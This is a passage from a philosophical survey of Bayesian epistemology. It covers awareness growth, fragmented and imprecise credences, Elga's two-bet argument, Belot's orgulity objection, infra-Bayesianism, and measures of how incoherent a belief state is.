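| Bob | Tails, lion | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Another tenant | Tails, Stonehenge | no credence | 20% | 20% |
| Any tenant | Any tails | 50% | 60% | 50% |

If every old ratio had to stay the same, "Bob" and "any tenant" would remain equally likely, so the other tenant would get a credence of zero. A rule that preserves only the ratio of landlord to Bob works for the flat, but for the coin it would lower heads to 40%, which is absurd for a fair coin. The old credences are the same in both cases but the right responses differ, so no rule based only on the old credences and the logical relations among the propositions can get both right.

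Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, adds a case without any hidden clue. You know nothing about your friend Jan's politics and give 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. You might reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, as you would have if you had known of all four from the start. Liberal is now twice as probable as conservative. This case is less persuasive than the coin, since you don't have to give each kind of liberal the same probability as the other positions, but under reverse Bayesianism you would not be allowed to.

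### Replies

A defender of the rule can say that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once you have thought of the party, so no ratio between old propositions has changed. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc. It also means the rule forbids very little, since a defender could attribute any inconvenient change in a ratio to a change of meaning.

Another reply is that you respond in two steps. You first become aware of the party and keep the old ratios, and then you revise them in a separate act of learning. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step. Unless something limits that step, you could obey the rule for an instant and then end up with any credences at all.

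In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) instead has the agent decide which new propositions correspond to which old ones before applying any rule about ratios. In the flat, you might decide that "a tenant" had just been another name for Bob, and keep the ratio of your credence in the landlord to your credence in Bob. For the coin, you might decide that "lion" had just been another name for tails, and keep the ratio of heads to tails. With decisions like these, reverse Bayesianism can handle both cases. Roussos recommends making these decisions conservatively but leaves them to the agent, who needs some basis for them besides its old credences.

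Mahtani thinks an agent can already have an attitude towards a possibility she has never consciously considered. Suppose a guest hears someone singing, and the singer shouts that she is another tenant. A first-time guest in what looks like communal housing would be mildly surprised, while an old friend who has stayed many times would be astonished. Neither had consciously considered another tenant, so some earlier difference in attitude must explain their reactions. If we count such attitudes as credences, and new evidence brought the possibility to mind, ordinary conditionalization can explain the change. Mahtani admits that more is needed when a possibility simply occurs to someone. She also sets aside radically new concepts, for which the agent may have had no attitude at all.

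### Work from 2025

Schipper shows that a little doubt about the prior can make an agent appear to break reverse Bayesianism. Suppose an agent gives 90% to the view that a novel and poems are equally likely and 10% to the view that a novel is twice as likely as poems, and acts on whichever view it trusts most. It then thinks of paperbacks and hardbacks. Neither view specifies how novels and poems divide between the two formats, so each can be extended in many ways. If the agent spreads the 90% evenly over ten extensions of the first view, each gets 9%. If it considers only one extension of the second view, that extension keeps the full 10% and becomes the one the agent trusts most. The agent now treats a novel as twice as likely as poems, although every extension preserves the ratio in the view it came from.

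The switch depends on the agent acting on a single view. If it averaged the views, its credence in a novel would be 51.7% both before and after. But a bounded agent may be able to work with only one detailed model at a time, in which case it could well switch this way.

In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), one party offers contracts to another, whose type (its costs, for example) is hidden. The second party can reveal possibilities that the first had never considered, but it will do so only when it benefits, so the disclosure is evidence about its type. The paper therefore applies reverse Bayesianism only to the types that the first party cannot rule out after becoming aware of the new possibilities.

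### What is left of the prior?

An agent can conditionalize while its set of possibilities stays the same, and extend its distribution by choosing new probabilities when the set grows. Macé and colleagues go further and have the agent specify a whole new prior each time, as Alice does. Either way, the agent has a series of priors, and the earlier ones do not determine the later ones.

The usual arguments for conditionalization do little to settle how an agent's earlier and later belief states should be related when its awareness grows. Pettigrew applies six of them to this case and gets three different norms. One allows any new credences, one imposes modest limits, and one is implausibly strict. This is not surprising, since several of the arguments concern plans, and Carol cannot plan a response to short stories before she has heard of them. But she can expect to hear of something new. In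 a talk based on joint work with Steele, Stefánsson argues that rationality places surprisingly strict constraints on how an agent may expect to respond when its awareness grows, but hardly any on the response itself.

The other option is an ur-prior that already covers ideas the agent doesn't have yet. Pettigrew notes that views like Hedden's, which don't rely on the agent's old credences, can readily handle awareness growth. But some of these views tell the agent to spread its credence as evenly as the evidence allows. In Jan's case, that gives liberals a credence of 1/3 or 1/2 depending on whether the list has one entry or two for them, so the supposedly unique answer changes with the agent's vocabulary.

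Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, finds the same dependence in priors that favour hypotheses with short descriptions, as AIXI's does. In a language where only fairies have short descriptions, fairies would be very probable. The ideal language would match nature's real divisions, but discovering those divisions is one of the main aims of inquiry, so requiring agents to start with a prior in that language would require them to know much of what they are trying to find out. Pruss would settle for a language that suits human communication. A revolutionary theory may then need such a long description that its prior probability is far too low.

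An ur-prior is therefore most plausible for possibilities the agent could already describe, such as another tenant in the flat. If a theory needs new concepts, the agent has neither a credence in it nor a settled disposition to form one before discovering it, and its belief state afterwards has to include judgements that no earlier state contained.

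## Could an agent have several probability distributions at once?

According to two proposals, an agent can have several probability distributions at once, not just one after another. In the first, called fragmentation, the agent's mind has parts that each hold a coherent distribution, and the current task determines which part guides the agent. In the second, the agent has imprecise credences, which means a set of distributions represents its opinion. It uses the whole set together and updates every distribution on the same evidence. Philosophers use fragmentation to explain how people fail to combine what they know, and imprecise credences for cases where the evidence seems too limited to support an exact probability.

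### Fragmentation

David Lewis gave the classic example in 1982. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway near it ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. At most two of these beliefs can be true, so coherent credences in them add up to no more than 2. Someone who is 90% confident of each has credences that add up to 2.7.

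Lewis's explanation was that no part of his mind held all three beliefs. In one fragment of his beliefs, the street ran east to west and the railway ran parallel to it, while in another, the railway ran north to south and the street ran parallel to it. He used different fragments in different situations and never had to act on both at once. When he put them together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

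Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, build a decision theory on this idea, which Robert Stalnaker also helped to develop. Suppose two people need a six-letter word ending in MT for a crossword. Both can spell "dreamt", and both would say yes if asked whether it is an English word ending in MT, but one fills in the answer and the other is stuck. To describe the second person, Elga and Rayo use a table in which each row pairs a kind of situation with a probability distribution. When "dreamt" has come to mind, she uses a distribution that gives high probability to the facts about the word and its spelling; otherwise, she uses one that doesn't. In each situation, she should maximize expected utility using the distribution in the corresponding row. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a table with a single row.

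The table explains failures of recall by showing that the solver has the information for one purpose but not another. In *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), Elga and Rayo use the same idea to help explain the difference between knowing a fact and knowing how to do something. A bank manager who can dial a safe's combination but can't recite it has access to it only while dialling.

Failures of inference are harder to explain. Suppose Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a difficult logic problem within seconds. The answer is on a note nearby, so Watson should obviously look at it. But a coherent Watson is already certain of the answer, so the standard theory implies that even the slight effort of looking is wasted.

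We could let Watson's credences be incoherent, but some limits should remain. For example, he shouldn't be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo show that no single set of credences can achieve the natural compromise of respecting only the *obvious* entailments. Suppose A obviously entails B, B obviously entails C, and so on up to Z. If Watson respects each step, his credence never falls along the chain, so it is at least as high in Z as in A. A long proof is a chain of this kind, so he would also have to respect the entailment from its premises to its conclusion, however surprising the conclusion is.

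If Watson has several probability distributions, he can respect each step of the chain without respecting the whole chain at once. When he attends to A and B, the link between them is available to him, and when he turns to B and C, the next link is. He can choose what to think about next by expected utility, as he would make any other choice. On this theory, rationality often requires people to think in ways that unify their fragments, but it doesn't require them to unify them completely.

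However, each fragment is still coherent, so it gives credence 1 to every theorem, and Watson can't be missing the mathematical fact itself. One answer, which goes back to Stalnaker, is that he doesn't know whether a certain *sentence* expresses a truth. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* gives an example where this works. Someone walking around in a T-shirt may say they don't know whether it is above 50 degrees Fahrenheit. They know how warm it is but are unsure what "50 degrees Fahrenheit" means.

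Schwarz thinks this explanation can't be complete. Suppose a poor chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. You could explain the mistake one move at a time, and the player would already know each thing you said. The player understands all the words but has failed to put the facts together. Schwarz thinks fragmentation is a promising but crude account of such cases. People can typically combine two or three of the relevant facts but not seven or eight, and the fragmentation models he knows don't explain why.

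### Are fragments too cheap?

Aaron Norby raised a different worry in 2014. If we may add a fragment whenever someone's behaviour changes, we can fit any behaviour. For example, if someone remembers a name at breakfast and forgets it at lunch, we can assign a separate fragment to each occasion. The table then lists what the person does without explaining it.

Elga and Rayo reply that the situations in a good table must be specific enough to capture what the person does, but general enough to give a reasonably systematic description. This is a partial answer, since it doesn't say how specific they should be. The same problem came up with the added events that make any change of credence look like conditionalization, and the remedy is similar. The row for "dreamt has come to mind" predicts that the stuck solver will succeed if she happens to read the word in a newspaper, whereas the lunch row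 predicts only more forgetting at lunch. So some fragments explain behaviour, but someone has to show this case by case.

A theory of how thinkers process the information they have may explain the same failures better. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes this approach from fragmentation. Schwarz suggests something similar, comparing the mind to a database that stores information in many formats, some of it badly indexed. On this view, the stuck solver has a single store of information but can't search it by the last two letters of a word. This also helps explain why seven facts are harder to combine than two, though Schwarz doubts that the process has a simple general description.

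Fragmentation may also be useful. Elga and Rayo mention Andy Egan's suggestion that creatures with senses like ours may need it. Our senses make mistakes, and in some circumstances we immediately believe what we perceive. In a fully unified mind, one misperception would at once affect everything else the agent believes, whereas fragmentation can confine the damage to one fragment until the agent has checked.

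The drawback is that the fragments can be inconsistent with each other. Suppose Ann is 60% confident of rain when she plans a picnic and 40% confident when she packs her bag. Each fragment is coherent on its own, but a bookmaker could profit from the gap between them, as he could from two people who disagree. No single prior describes her. Evidence that reaches one fragment may not reach the other, so she has several series of belief states at once.

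### Imprecise credences

An agent with imprecise credences has a unified opinion, but not an exact one. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), Elga gives the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems unjustified. Lack of evidence alone doesn't explain this, because you also know very little about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, and there 50% is clearly about right. For the bag, many philosophers would say that your credence should be a range, such as 10% to 80%.

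The range comes from a set of distributions, each of which gives toothpaste an exact credence. When evidence arrives, the agent conditionalizes every member on it. Suppose an agent's credences in rain range from 10% to 80%, and in every member, as in the rain table, a falling barometer is one and a half times as probable if it will rain as if it won't. When the barometer falls, the odds on rain rise by half in every member, so the range becomes 14.3% to 85.7%.

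The usual decision rule is to prefer one act to another only if it has higher expected utility on every member of the set. In the umbrella example, leaving the umbrella at home is better whenever the credence in rain is below 55%. If the range is 10% to 80%, leaving it is better on some members and worse on others, so the agent has no preference. If the range is 60% to 80%, taking the umbrella is better on every member.

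Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If the agent were indifferent, a slightly nicer umbrella, with utility 4.6 instead of 4.5, would make it prefer taking the umbrella. Here the agent still has no preference, because its probability distributions still rank the options differently.

With three or more options, the rule can permit an act that isn't best on any member of the set. Suppose an agent must choose between a bet that yields 10 units of utility if it rains, a bet that yields 10 if it stays dry, and a certain 4. On every member, at least one bet has an expected utility of 5 or more, so the certain 4 is never best. But it is better than the bet on rain if the probability of rain is below 0.4, and better than the bet on dry weather if that probability is above 0.6. If the set has members of both kinds, neither bet is better than the certain 4 on every member, so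 the rule permits taking the 4. Isaac Levi's stricter rule forbids this, because it requires an act to be best on at least one member.

#### Is one number always arbitrary?

The main argument for imprecision is that agents often have no reason to hold one exact credence rather than another. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, you know only that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If you spread your credence evenly over the possible side lengths, the probability that the next cube's side is at most half a metre is 1/2. If you spread it evenly over the possible face areas, the probability is 1/4, and over the possible volumes it is 1/8. Nothing in the problem favours one of these answers, so any exact number you chose would be arbitrary.

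Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, thinks most people already accept part of this, since nobody would say that the chance of rain is 0.50496847. That is true, but it is weak evidence, because someone could have an exact probability without being able to state it, just as a person can have an exact weight without being able to state it to eight decimal places.

Critics object that a range replaces one arbitrary number with two. Why should it run from 10% to 80%, and not from 12% to 77%? Defenders usually reply that the ends are vague, like the boundary between a heap of sand and a few grains, and that a range still removes some arbitrariness. Critics can then ask how strong a reason must be to narrow the range. If every weak hunch counts, the range shrinks almost to a single number, but if none does, even the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow becomes hard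 to justify. There is no agreed standard, and both sides rely on intuition.

The agent could also use a weighted average of the distributions in the set, but if it had no reason to favour one distribution over another, it has no reason to favour particular weights either. Equal weights don't help, because they depend on how we divide up the possibilities, as with the cubes.

A more practical complaint is that people have to choose anyway, so they need a best guess. Andreas Mogensen argued in 2020 that the rule above can't even settle whether to give to the Against Malaria Foundation or to the Make-a-Wish Foundation. Bed nets may affect population growth, with consequences lasting for centuries, and the expected value of those consequences is positive on some reasonable distributions and negative on others. Defenders answer that the rule still settles ordinary choices, such as whether to cross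 a road blindfolded. They add that when it doesn't settle a choice, the agent can decide on other grounds, such as a duty to the people in front of it, without pretending to know the total consequences. This seems a fair reply for someone who cares about such duties, but it doesn't help someone who cares only about total consequences.

Imprecision can also spread oddly from one credence to another. Suppose your credence in H ranges from 10% to 80%, and a fair coin has landed out of sight, so your credence in heads is exactly 50%. A friend who knows whether H is true then tells you that the coin landed heads if and only if H is true. Your credence in heads now has to match your credence in H, so it also becomes 10% to 80%. If your friend had said that the coin landed heads if and only if H is false, it would have become 20% to 90%. You could therefore have predicted that your credence in heads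 would become less precise either way. Philosophers call this dilation, and Roger White used it in 2010 to argue against imprecise credences.

### Elga's two bets

In his own argument, Elga offers an agent two bets in quick succession on H, the claim that it will rain tomorrow. The agent knows in advance that both bets are coming, cares only about money, and will not change its opinion of H between them.

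| | If H is true | If H is false | A good bet if the credence in H is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | below 60% |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | above 40% |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | anything |

An agent with an exact credence will never refuse both bets, because no credence is both above 60% and below 40%. But if the agent's range is 10% to 80%, each bet is worth taking at some probabilities in the range and not at others, so the decision rule lets the agent refuse both. If it does, it gets nothing, although taking both would have guaranteed $5. Elga considers this plainly irrational and concludes that a perfectly rational agent has exact credences.

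Levi accepted the consequence and held that refusing both can be rational. Others have looked for a stricter rule, and Elga answers several of them:

- **Use the midpoint.** The agent could act as if its credence were 45%. Then it must value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which is as arbitrary as an exact credence.
- **Narrow the range.** Refusing bet A could shrink the range to 60% to 80%, so that the agent takes bet B. By the same rule, putting on a rain poncho would make the agent confident that it will rain, although it has learned nothing about the weather.
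- **Make a plan.** On refusing bet A, the agent could plan to take bet B and then stick to the plan. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. After refusing bet A, she faces exactly the same gains and losses from bet B as she would if nobody had ever offered her bet A. He sees no reason why she must take it in one case and not in the other.
- **Judge the sequence.** Perhaps each refusal is rational and only the pair is irrational. Elga gives the same answer, since Sally's position is the same whether or not refusing bet B would complete a forbidden pair.

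Roberts (2013) replies in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* that the argument fails if imprecise credences are a case of vagueness. This has some merit, because if it is vague which exact credence an agent has, then refusing both bets is a mistake however the credence is made exact, even if neither refusal is definitely the mistake. But a set of this kind describes a single vague credence, and many defenders of imprecision want to describe an agent that has no single credence, vague or not.

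Lennertz, in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, develops Sarah Moss's suggestion that an agent should identify with one exact credence when it has to decide. If the agent identifies with 70% when it refuses bet A, and keeps identifying with 70%, it will take bet B. This reply works only if the agent has a reason not to switch to 30% between the bets.

The planning reply is stronger than Elga allows. An agent that compares whole plans in advance finds that taking both bets beats refusing both on every distribution in its set, so its own decision rule excludes refusing both. It remains open whether Sally has to carry out the plan after she has decided on bet A. Elga also limits his conclusion to perfect rationality. He allows that some theories of choice with ranges of probabilities may describe how a non-ideal agent should act, and his argument doesn't count against those theories.

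### Must a Bayesian be certain of success?

A different argument favours sets of distributions. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) accuses Bayesians of a kind of arrogance ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Suppose an agent sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether it is periodic, meaning that it repeats one finite block forever. The agent succeeds if its credence in "periodic" eventually stays on the correct side of 50%.

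Call the agent open-minded if, whatever it has seen so far, some further digits would bring its credence to 50% or more and others would bring it below 50%. Someone who controls the digits can always defeat such an agent:

1. Add digits that look periodic until the credence is at least 50%.
2. Add digits that break the pattern until it falls below 50%.
3. Repeat both steps forever.

Belot proves that such sequences are typical in a topological sense. If two players take turns adding blocks of digits, and one wants to confuse the agent, that player can always succeed, whatever the other adds. Yet an agent that starts from one prior and conditionalizes must give its own failure a probability of zero.

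An outcome can be typical in Belot's sense and still be improbable. The player who confuses the agent could also keep the share of 1s from ever settling, by adding longer and longer runs of each digit. It is therefore typical for the share never to settle, although with a fair coin it settles at one half with probability 1. So an agent may have good reason to think its failure unlikely. Belot's complaint still counts against requiring the probability of failure to be exactly zero.

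According to *Pride and Probability*, success is typical for several classes of problem, though every sufficiently complex class contains some for which it isn't. Elga replied to Belot in 2016 by dropping countable additivity, the rule that credences in infinitely many exclusive possibilities add up to the credence that one of them is true. Without this rule, an agent can give its own failure a positive probability. Gong and colleagues object that the "modest" credences offered in reply to Belot support deceptive credences, which converge to certainty in something false.

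Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, keeps countable additivity and gives the agent a set of priors. He compares the set to a parliament, whose opinion can differ from that of every member. The set succeeds only if, from some point on, *all* its members stay on the correct side of 50%. This can fail even if each member eventually succeeds. Suppose the sequence is all 0s and, for any number of digits, some member of the set needs more than that number to become convinced. Each member eventually becomes convinced, but at no point are all of them convinced.

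Weatherson constructs a set that is open-minded and still gives itself at least a 50% chance of failure. Every member is certain of its own success, but gives 50% probability to a collection of sequences that would keep confusing some other member. He admits that no rational person would have this set, and that its modesty is fragile. Once the digits have clearly repeated, the members all agree, and the set is as certain of success as any single prior. His proof therefore shows only that an agent with a set of priors can be both open-minded and modest, which an agent with a single prior can't be.

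### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents without realizability, meaning that their hypotheses do not include the true world. Their main idea is that a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis that every second digit of a sequence is 0 corresponds to the set of *all* distributions on which those digits are 0, whatever they imply about the other digits. This hypothesis can be true even if the whole sequence is too complicated for the agent to describe.

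The agent chooses the policy whose lowest expected utility across the set of distributions is highest. Suppose it earns $1 for each digit it guesses correctly. It guesses 0 for every second digit and is always right. For the others it tosses a coin, which earns an expected 50 cents per digit however those digits are generated. It can therefore expect at least 75 cents per digit on average, even though it has no opinion about half of them.

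Updating needs some care. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets $1. If it isn't, the agent chooses between a $1 bet on red and a $1 bet on black.

| Lowest chance of winning $1 | Choose red | Choose black |
|---|---|---|
| Judged before the draw | 1/3 | 2/3 |
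| After conditionalizing every member on "not yellow" | 1/3 | 0 |

Before the draw, choosing black is the better plan, because it wins on all 60 balls that aren't red. But once the agent hears "not yellow" and conditionalizes each distribution separately, it has to consider that there may be no black balls, so it switches to red. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this reversal by also keeping track, for each distribution, of how probable the observation was and what the agent would have won if the observation had been different. With these included, the comparison after the draw is the same as before, so the agent still chooses black.

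An agent of this kind also takes both of Elga's bets if it knows that both are coming, because that is the only plan whose worst case is a gain. But its choice now depends on what it would have won in cases it knows did not happen, which is what Elga found mysterious about Sally's plan. The worst-case rule can also be too pessimistic. If a hypothesis leaves so much open that every policy might end in the same disaster, the rule ranks all the policies equally.

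### Is a set of priors easier for a finite agent?

A set of distributions can be easier to store than a single unrestricted distribution, which is too big to store if it covers a few hundred propositions. To store a set, the agent can write down a few constraints, such as "rain is between 10% and 80%" and "rain is more likely than snow", and let the set contain every distribution that satisfies them. Weatherson thinks of sets in roughly this way. He treats the agent's comparisons of what is more likely as the basic facts and the distributions as a way to represent them.

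To use the constraints, however, the agent has to know whether any distribution satisfies them all, which can be as hard as the network problems described earlier. For example, a single constraint that gives a long logical formula a credence of 1 can be satisfied if and only if the formula can be true.

Sets can also make learning harder. The agent described earlier thinks a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. If it wants to assume nothing, its set includes every credence in "two thirds" strictly between 0% and 100%. After ten more heads than tails, each member's odds on "two thirds" are 1,024 times what they were. But some members started so close to 0% that they are still near it, and the set still covers everything between 0% and 100%. Had the range started at 10% to 90%, it would now run from 99.1% to 99.99%. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief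 Inertia* examines this problem for the view that the set should include every credence function compatible with the evidence. To learn anything, the agent has to exclude some priors at the start, and it needs a reason for excluding them.

Using a set of probability distributions doesn't help with logical uncertainty either. Every distribution in the set is coherent, so each one assigns probability 1 to every theorem. An agent that hasn't calculated a digit of pi therefore can't use a range of probabilities to express its doubt about that digit. The distributions also leave out any possibility the agent has never thought of.

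Ranges do help with small errors of arithmetic. The semi-coherent agent described earlier had a credence of 28% in A and B together, when its other credences implied 30%. If it replaces 28% with a range of 25% to 31%, some coherent distributions fit its credences again. But it has to guess how large its errors are, and if the range is too narrow, no coherent distribution fits. An agent whose exact credences conflict still has to act on them, and no set of coherent distributions contains its actual belief state.

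## What makes one incoherent belief state better than another?

No realistic agent is fully coherent. An agent that gives 51% to rain and 50% to no rain is incoherent, and so is an agent that is certain of both. A standard that only separates coherent agents from incoherent ones treats these two alike, so it is of little use to them.

In 1996 Lyle Zynda compared coherence to the specification a machinist works from. No lathe produces a perfect cylinder, but a nearly cylindrical part works better than a lumpy one. To apply this to beliefs, we need a way to measure how far a belief state is from coherence and a reason to think that closer is better. Julia Staffel offers both in her 2019 book *Unsettled Thoughts*. According to Jackson's *Settling the Unsettled*, Staffel distinguishes goods that benefit us only when we fully attain them from goods that benefit us even when we partly attain them.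 The runner-up for a dream job gets none of the job's benefits, but someone who has half learned a language can already use it. Staffel argues that coherence is a good of the second kind, so a partly coherent belief state can have some of its benefits.

### Distance from coherence

A belief state's distance from coherence is its distance from the nearest coherent state that covers the same propositions:

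I(c) = the smallest value of d(c, y), where c is the agent's belief state, y is any coherent state, and d measures the distance between two states

The simplest choice for d is the Manhattan distance, which adds up how much each credence would have to change. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in X and 0.6 in not-X. The two credences should add up to 1, so they have to fall by a total of 0.2, which is the agent's distance from coherence. Several coherent states tie for nearest, including 0.6 and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.4 and 0.6. If we use straight-line distance instead, the only nearest state is 0.5 and 0.5.

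The Manhattan distance can also be interpreted as an amount of money. In the earlier Dutch book about rain, an agent with these credences was sure to lose 20 cents on two $1 bets. With $1,000 bets it would lose $200, so the size of a sure loss is meaningful only if we limit the stakes. De Bona and Staffel (2021) explain in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that if no bet may have a stake above $1, the largest loss a bookmaker can guarantee equals the agent's Manhattan distance from coherence, in dollars.

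Dividing the loss by the total stakes instead would hide some errors. Suppose two agents have opinions about ten unrelated propositions. One makes the mistake above about a single proposition, and the other makes it about all ten. Dividing by the total stakes gives 0.10 for both, whereas with a $1 limit on each bet, the first agent loses $0.20 and the second $2. In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel (2015) compares several measures of an agent's total incoherence and favours one based on Dutch books, together with a matching distance. In her book she uses the $1 limit on each bet.

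### A path that improves accuracy and reduces losses

Coherence also makes credences more accurate. The squared-error score is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false), and lower scores are better. The agent with credence 0.6 in both X and not-X scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether X is true or false.

| Credence in X and in not-X | Score if X is true | Score if X is false | Sure loss on two $1 bets |
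|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 | $0.20 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.505 | $0.10 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | $0 |

The agent doesn't need to know whether X is true to see that 0.5 and 0.5 would be more accurate. James Joyce introduced this kind of argument for coherence in 1998. On a wide class of accuracy scores, every incoherent state has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible case, and no coherent state has such an alternative.

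This tells us nothing about states that are only partly repaired, like the middle row of the table. De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, showed that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy, and in 2018 they showed that one path can also reduce the guaranteed loss. From any incoherent belief state, there is a straight path to a coherent one on which every step improves accuracy in every possible case and makes the largest guaranteed loss smaller. The conditions are:

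- The agent has credences in finitely many sentences, built with "and", "or" and "not".
- Each bet has the same maximum stake.
- The score adds up the penalties for the separate credences, and a small change in a credence makes only a small change in the score.
- The score is **strictly proper**, meaning that every coherent agent expects its own credences to score best. Squared error passes this test. Absolute error fails it, because an agent that is 60% confident of rain would expect a better score for claiming to be certain.
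- The score is **convex**, meaning that a state halfway between two others never scores worse than the average of their scores.

The reasoning is short:

1. Let T be the coherent state nearest to the agent's own, using the distance that goes with the score. For squared error, this is straight-line distance. T is more accurate than the agent's state in every case.
2. By convexity, a state halfway to T scores no worse than the average of the agent's score and T's score. So it too is more accurate than the agent's state in every case.
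3. An average of two coherent states is also coherent. So if the agent averages its credences with T, it can do the same with the coherent state nearest to it in Manhattan distance, and the result is a coherent state half as far away as before. The largest guaranteed loss therefore falls by at least half.

The same reasoning works for any other fraction of the path.

Any straight path to a coherent state reduces the guaranteed loss, but only some of these paths guarantee better accuracy. For example, if the agent lowers only its credence in not-X, it reaches 0.6 in X and 0.4 in not-X, which is coherent and removes the sure loss. But if X is false, its score worsens from 0.52 to 0.72.

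The nearest coherent state also depends on the measure of distance. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines Amira, a flu expert with credences of 0.5 in X and 0.1 in not-X. Minimizing squared distance adds 0.2 to each, giving 0.7 and 0.3. Minimizing the generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure, multiplies both by the same factor, giving about 0.83 and 0.17.

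Pettigrew shows that the choice of distance measure can depend on how one combines opinions. Amira's colleague Benito has credence 0.2 in X and 0.6 in not-X. With squared distance, repairing both experts' credences and then averaging them gives 0.5 in X, and so does averaging first. With the other measure, repairing first gives 0.54 and averaging first gives 0.5. Someone who already combines opinions by simple averaging therefore has a reason to use squared distance, but an agent working alone may not.

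### Comparing states that are not on the same path

Credences of 0.9 in X and 0.2 in not-X are closer to coherence than credences of 0.6 in each, because they add up to 1.1 instead of 1.2. They are also far more accurate if X is true, with a total squared error of 0.05 against 0.52, but far less accurate if X is false, with 1.45 against 0.52. Neither state is guaranteed to be more accurate, so the theorem doesn't determine which is better.

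A different comparison covers every pair of states. It uses the largest improvement in score that some other state would guarantee over each one. From 0.6 and 0.6, moving to 0.5 and 0.5 improves the score by 0.02 in either case. From 0.9 and 0.2, the best guaranteed improvement is only 0.005, from moving to 0.85 and 0.15. These figures are also the squared distances of the two states from coherence. The largest guaranteed gain in accuracy exactly equals the distance from coherence, measured this way, for every incoherent state and every score that meets the conditions above, even without convexity.

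One incoherent belief state may be better than another if it gives up less of a guaranteed gain. If Ann turns down an extra $90 that she could have had whatever happened, and Bob turns down an extra $1, Ann seems to have made the worse decision, even if she ends up richer because her other investments did well. Someone who judges credences by their accuracy can likewise say that a belief state is worse the more guaranteed accuracy it gives up, but this is an additional principle, and no conclusive argument supports it. A state that gives up little guaranteed accuracy can still be very far from the truth.

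### Do smaller sure losses mean better decisions?

Staffel treats a smaller guaranteed loss as a sign that credences guide action better. Konek disagrees in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*. In his example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. Joshua's credence in heads is 20%, as it should be, but his credence in tails is also 20%. The nearest coherent state in straight-line distance is 50% for each, although his evidence supports 20% for heads and 80% for tails.

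Now Joshua has to choose between two options. The cautious one is worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if tails, and the bold one is worth −1 if heads and 6 if tails. Given the known chances, the cautious option has an expected value of 3.8 and the bold one 4.6. The bold option is better whenever the probability of heads is below one third. Because Joshua's credences don't add up to 1, his choice can depend on which credence he uses.

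| Credence in heads and in tails | Sure loss on two $1 bets | Choice using heads | Choice using tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | $0.60 | Bold | Cautious |
| 35% and 35% | $0.30 | Cautious | Cautious |
| 50% and 50% | $0 | Cautious | Cautious |
| 20% and 50% | $0.30 | Bold | Cautious |
| 20% and 80% | $0 | Bold | Bold |

As Joshua moves towards 50% and 50%, his sure loss shrinks, but he loses the one credence that was guiding him well. Moving towards 20% and 80% reduces the sure loss just as fast and never makes his choice worse. It also makes his credences more accurate in expectation, given the known chances. Halfway to 20% and 80%, his expected squared-error score is 0.41, compared with 0.545 halfway to 50% and 50%.

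Konek adds that conspiracy theorists and expert forecasters may both be perfectly coherent, so that neither group is open to a Dutch book. Yet the forecasters' credences are much better for making decisions. This seems to be a decisive objection to measuring practical value by the sure loss. The sure loss is only what an agent would lose to a bookmaker who exploits its inconsistencies, and most decisions don't involve such a bookmaker.

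Konek keeps Staffel's strategy but changes the measure. For each choice between two options, he calculates how far the option an agent would choose using a given credence falls short of the better one, then averages these shortfalls over the choices the agent might face. This average is a strictly proper score, so for every incoherent state, some coherent state guides action better on average over those choices, whatever turns out to be true. He also proves that some small step towards coherence improves both accuracy and guidance, as long as the accuracy and guidance scores are similar enough.

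That condition can fail. Two other common scores, the logarithmic and the spherical, are each similar enough to the squared-error score but not to each other. If we measure accuracy with one of them and guidance with the other, no step towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both for an agent with credences of 0.9 and 0.2. Konek doesn't defend the condition, and he proves the result only for agents with credences in a single proposition and its negation. So we have some reason to expect that becoming more coherent can improve both accuracy and decisions, but no general proof yet.

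### Coherence and evidence

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson pointed out in 2012 that Joshua's case also raises a problem for judging belief states by their accuracy. Every state that is guaranteed to be more accurate than his 20% and 20% has a credence in heads above 20%, which contradicts what he knows about the coin. Joyce answers that the guarantee shows only that Joshua's state is defective. It isn't a reason to adopt any of the more accurate states, because a state can be better than a defective one and still not be good.

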